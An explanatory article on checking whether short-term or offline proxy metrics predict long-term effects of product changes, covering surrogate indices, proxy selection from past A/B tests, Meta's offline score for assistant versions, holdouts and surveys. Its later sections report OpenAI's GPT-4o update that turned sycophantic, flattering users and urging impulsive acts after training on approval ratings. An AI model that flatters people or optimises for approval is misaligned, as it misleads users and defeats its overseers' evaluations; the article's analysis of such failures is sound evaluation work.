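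Hidden common causes, such as how much free time people have, are also a problem for online services. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that ignoring such causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, gathered at a workshop, broadly expected this bias. It also cites a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which methods based on non-experimental data sometimes got even the direction of the effect wrong.

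The index can still be useful for decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compares the index's estimates with revenue over 18 months and finds the two indistinguishable once the index has more than a month of data. Using revenue from the first one to six months to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on existing practice.

The workshop's participants often preferred a simpler proxy, the short-term effect on the outcome itself. In 200 tests at Netflix, a decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is consistent with the job-training result, where the early effect had the right sign but was a bad guide to the size of the benefit. The participants mostly judged proxies by whether they led to the right decision, which is an easier test than whether they predicted the size of the effect. They also distrusted complicated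 indices because colleagues want to know why a number moved.

### Choosing a proxy from past A/B tests

A company with hundreds of past A/B tests can learn from those instead. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, score a proxy by how closely its measured effect in a new experiment should follow the true long-term effect:

quality = alignment / √(1 + noise / spread)

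Alignment is the correlation across experiments between the true effect on the proxy and the true effect on the outcome. Spread is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments, and noise is the variance that chance adds to one measurement. Suppose return visits are well aligned with the outcome, and finished conversations are less well aligned but easier to measure. Suppose also that in a test with 100,000 users, the noise is 8 times the spread for return visits and half the spread for finished conversations.

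| Proxy | Alignment | Quality with 100,000 users | Quality with 1 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Finished conversations | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. A small company that copies a large one's metrics may choose measures that are too noisy for its smaller experiments.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also combine several proxies, using a method that investors use to balance risk and return. Two measures that move together don't both get large weights. On 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, the combined proxy had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.26 for the best single measure. If effects follow normal distributions centred on zero, 0.30 means that the measured effect on the proxy has the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time. That is only slightly better than chance, but that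 figure includes many tests with effects close to zero, and a team can wait for clear results before acting.

Past experiments can make a proxy look better than it is when the proxy and the outcome are measured on the same users, because chance can push both in the same direction. In a synthetic example from the paper, the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, but the errors have a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects therefore have a correlation of about 0.53. The researchers use a statistical model to separate the effects from the errors. A team could also measure the proxy on half of the users and the outcome on the other half.

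Zito and colleagues looked at the same trade-off in 70 measures across more than 300 experiments. Measures that detected effects more often tended to agree less with the long-term outcome (the number of people using the service each day). They searched for combinations of measures where neither detection nor agreement could improve without worsening the other, chose one, and tested it on more than 500 related experiments over the following six months.

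Their proxy detected a significant effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term version of the outcome did. Where the long-term effect was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term version. The proxy never pointed clearly in the wrong direction, although the researchers have seen that happen in fewer than 1% of experiments in other analyses. But "long-term" meant only the last week of a 30-day experiment, so these results are weak evidence about effects that take a year. Both methods also assume that future changes will resemble past ones, and Zito and colleagues refit their proxy every five or six months.

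### Meta's test of an offline score

The proxies above still need real users for a week or two. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, tested a score that needs no real users. They work at Meta, where engineers produce more versions of an AI assistant than the company can test in seven-day live experiments, and they wanted to know which versions to try first.

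Each version answers 4,832 prompts from past conversations. A classifier estimates how likely a user is to start a new session within six hours of each answer. The raw score is the difference between the new version's average estimate and the current version's. The calibrated score comes from a formula with four inputs, including the raw score and whether the new version's model is in a higher, lower or equal capability tier.

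Li and colleagues fitted the formula to past experiments and then froze it. They compared its predictions with live results for 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments. Of these pairs, 286 came from an earlier set that included some of the data used in development, 90 from the first five experiments after the freeze, and 113 from the next eight. The score indicates a winner only when its whole margin of error lies on one side of zero.

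The raw score had a good record in the earlier data when the two versions came from different tiers. It then failed almost completely:

| Comparisons between tiers | Calls by the raw score | Correct | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier data | 64 | 57 | 6 |
| First later batch | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Second later batch | 32 | 1 | 31 |

A team that checked only past data would have trusted a score that then predicted the wrong direction. The past data did contain a warning. In eight comparisons where the raw score was unusually high, it made seven predictions, and six were in the wrong direction. All 22 of the later failures also had high raw scores. The score's good overall record hid its weakness at the top of the range, where a team looks for its best results.

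Li and colleagues summarise performance with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of calls that were correct, and recall is the share of clear live effects that the score called correctly. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either rate is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct calls / (calls + clear live effects)

In the second later batch, 68 of the 113 comparisons had a clear live effect. The calibrated score predicted a clear effect in 75 comparisons, and 58 of those predictions were correct, so its F1 was 2 × 58 / (75 + 68), or 81.1%.

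| Second later batch | Raw F1 | Calibrated F1 | Raw wrong-direction calls | Calibrated wrong-direction calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 113 comparisons | 34.3% | 81.1% | 31 | 0 |
| 35 between tiers | 3.0% | 97.1% | 31 | 0 |
| 78 within a tier | 63.0% | 66.7% | 0 | 0 |

Tossing a coin for every comparison would give an expected F1 of about 38%, so the raw score did slightly worse than chance. Giving each experiment equal weight lowers the calibrated score's F1 to 63.0%, partly because three of the eight experiments contained only one comparison.

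Much of the improvement came from knowing the model tier. In the first of the later batches, the tier alone correctly predicted the direction of all 22 comparisons between tiers, while the formula without the tier got all 22 wrong. The classifier still seems to add something. In a separate analysis of earlier experiments, F1 was 48.2% with the tier alone, 63.9% with the classifier alone, and 77.7% with both.

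Within a tier, calibration raised F1 by only 3.7 points, with a range of 0 to 11.1 when the researchers resampled whole experiments. This matters because Meta uses the score mainly to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), and most of those comparisons are within a tier. Of the 54 within-tier calls based on the calibrated score in the two later batches, only 25 matched a clear live effect, though none was clearly in the wrong direction. The score may therefore help a team choose what to test, but it isn't reliable enough to replace the live test.

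None of the 75 calls in the second batch was in the wrong direction, but even if the calls were independent, the true rate of wrong-direction calls could be as high as 4%. A call counts as wrong only if the live result is clearly in the opposite direction, so the 17 calls about comparisons with no clear live effect could not have counted as wrong.

### Other evaluators and simulated conversations

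Li and colleagues also tested five other offline evaluators that Meta was already using, a mix of judge models and rule-based checks. On a separate set of 157 comparisons, these had F1 scores of 46.7%, 45.8%, 43.9%, 16.7% and 0%, compared with 72.4% for the calibrated score and 55.0% for the raw score. The published rates imply that 122 of the comparisons had a clear live effect, so coin tosses would have had an F1 score of about 44%. Three of the five evaluators predicted engagement about as well as coin tosses would have, and two did worse.

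The five scores may be good at measuring something else, such as whether answers are correct. The calibrated score had also been fitted to past experiments, while these five had not. The raw score's lead over the best of the five was too small to be reliable. Two of the five results are approximate because the researchers had to read the figures from screenshots.

Another experiment tested whether the score improves when a simulated user continues each conversation. With 1,000 stored conversations, F1 rose from 68.2% with no added turns to 81.9% with three and 81.2% with four, then fell to 76.2% with eight. These figures follow a different scoring convention from the main results. Four turns were best for identifying the top versions. With a limited budget, extending conversations was also more effective than adding prompts. Continuing 250 conversations for three turns gave a higher F1 than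 using 5,000 prompts answered once.

The researchers used the same 130 comparisons to choose three or four turns and to measure the benefit. On a broader set of 218, three turns added 6.6 points, with a range from −6.7 to 23.7, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

The main test is unusually strong for this field because the team made each prediction before the corresponding experiment began. But the researchers decided how to analyse the results, including the split by tier, after they knew the outcomes. They also withhold the formula's coefficients, so nobody else can check the calibration or try the formula on another assistant. The study covers only experiments that Meta chose to run, so it can't show how many good versions the score would have discarded.

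It also doesn't test what happens once engineers optimise for the score. According to the supplement, the calibration data include measures of formatting and answer length. If these affect the score, an engineer who tunes a system prompt to raise it might change the layout of answers without making them more useful. To check for this, Meta would need to repeat the test on prompts that engineers had tuned to raise the score.

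### When the live metric is a poor guide

A proxy can predict live results perfectly and still lead to bad decisions if the live results measure the wrong thing. Li and colleagues acknowledge that engagement is not the same as users' welfare. A user may return within six hours because the assistant was useful or because it didn't solve their problem.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that went wrong in this way. The update, released on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

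The update had generally done well in offline tests, which OpenAI treated as a proxy for usefulness. In small A/B tests, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that users liked the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk.

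The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It then judged the result with an A/B test that used the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, so the test was much less independent than it looked.

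The validation procedure would not have prevented this release if the team had named thumbs-up ratings as the outcome, because even an offline score that predicted those ratings perfectly would have favoured it. OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). But the company recognised the problem within days of the release, so a longer A/B test with the same ratings might not have helped. OpenAI needed a measure that got worse when the model became too agreeable.

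### Long-term holdouts

In a long-term holdout, a company keeps a random group of users on the old version for months after everyone else gets the new one. This can reveal effects that reverse over time. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which Facebook removed some of the quality rules from a random group's feed. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and other items and were more active by most measures. After two years, they were less active than other users. When YouTube showed "trashy" videos less prominently, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the holdout group after three months.

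The workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare, and that published accounts make them seem more common than they are because reversals make interesting stories. They expected reversals mainly in particular cases, such as changes to content quality. Sycophancy seems closer to those cases than to an ordinary layout change.

A holdout mainly requires time and users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in a retention rate of 50%, a company needs about 157,000 people in each group. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the time, so each group would be a tiny share of them. A tutoring company that split 5,000 pupils into two equal groups would have the same chance of detecting a change only if it were at least about four points. Any company running a holdout also has to keep the old version running, and one group gets the worse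 product for months.

Zito and colleagues recommend a cumulative holdout, in which one group receives none of the changes that a team released based on a proxy. This takes fewer resources than a separate holdout for each change and shows whether the decisions helped overall, but not which ones did harm. No holdout can correct a bad outcome measure. If flattery keeps people coming back for years, it will look like a success in a two-year study of retention.

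### User surveys and expert review

A company can measure the outcome more directly by surveying users. It could ask them a week later whether the assistant's advice worked, instead of asking for a rating right after the conversation, when flattery may still affect their answer. But surveys interrupt users, and few may respond. If 80% of users are satisfied and the company wants to detect a change of two percentage points, it needs about 6,300 answers from each group. If one person in twenty replies, that requires 126,000 invitations per group. Those who reply may also differ from those who don't, and people may not know that they received bad advice.

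Experts can find problems that nobody has thought to measure by reading whole conversations, much as researchers do in open-world evaluations, and following up anything odd. This takes many hours of skilled people's time, covers few conversations and depends on the experts' taste. As with the lesson plans in StudentBench, experts may not prefer what helps people most.

The GPT-4o episode is also only one case, and people remember it because the testers' doubts proved justified. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. If they have doubts about half of all updates, being right once is weak evidence of good judgement.

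A company can test expert opinion as a proxy in the same way it would test an automatic score. Before each A/B test, testers would record whether they expected the update to help or harm users, and why. The company would later compare their predictions with a slower outcome, such as a survey after a month, and count how many were in the wrong direction.

Since the rollback, OpenAI has said that it will block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and that it will add tests for sycophancy and sometimes run an early trial with volunteers. A veto will delay some good updates. When experts and metrics disagree, a team can often do less harm by extending the test and adding a measure of whatever worries the experts, which delays the release by a few weeks.
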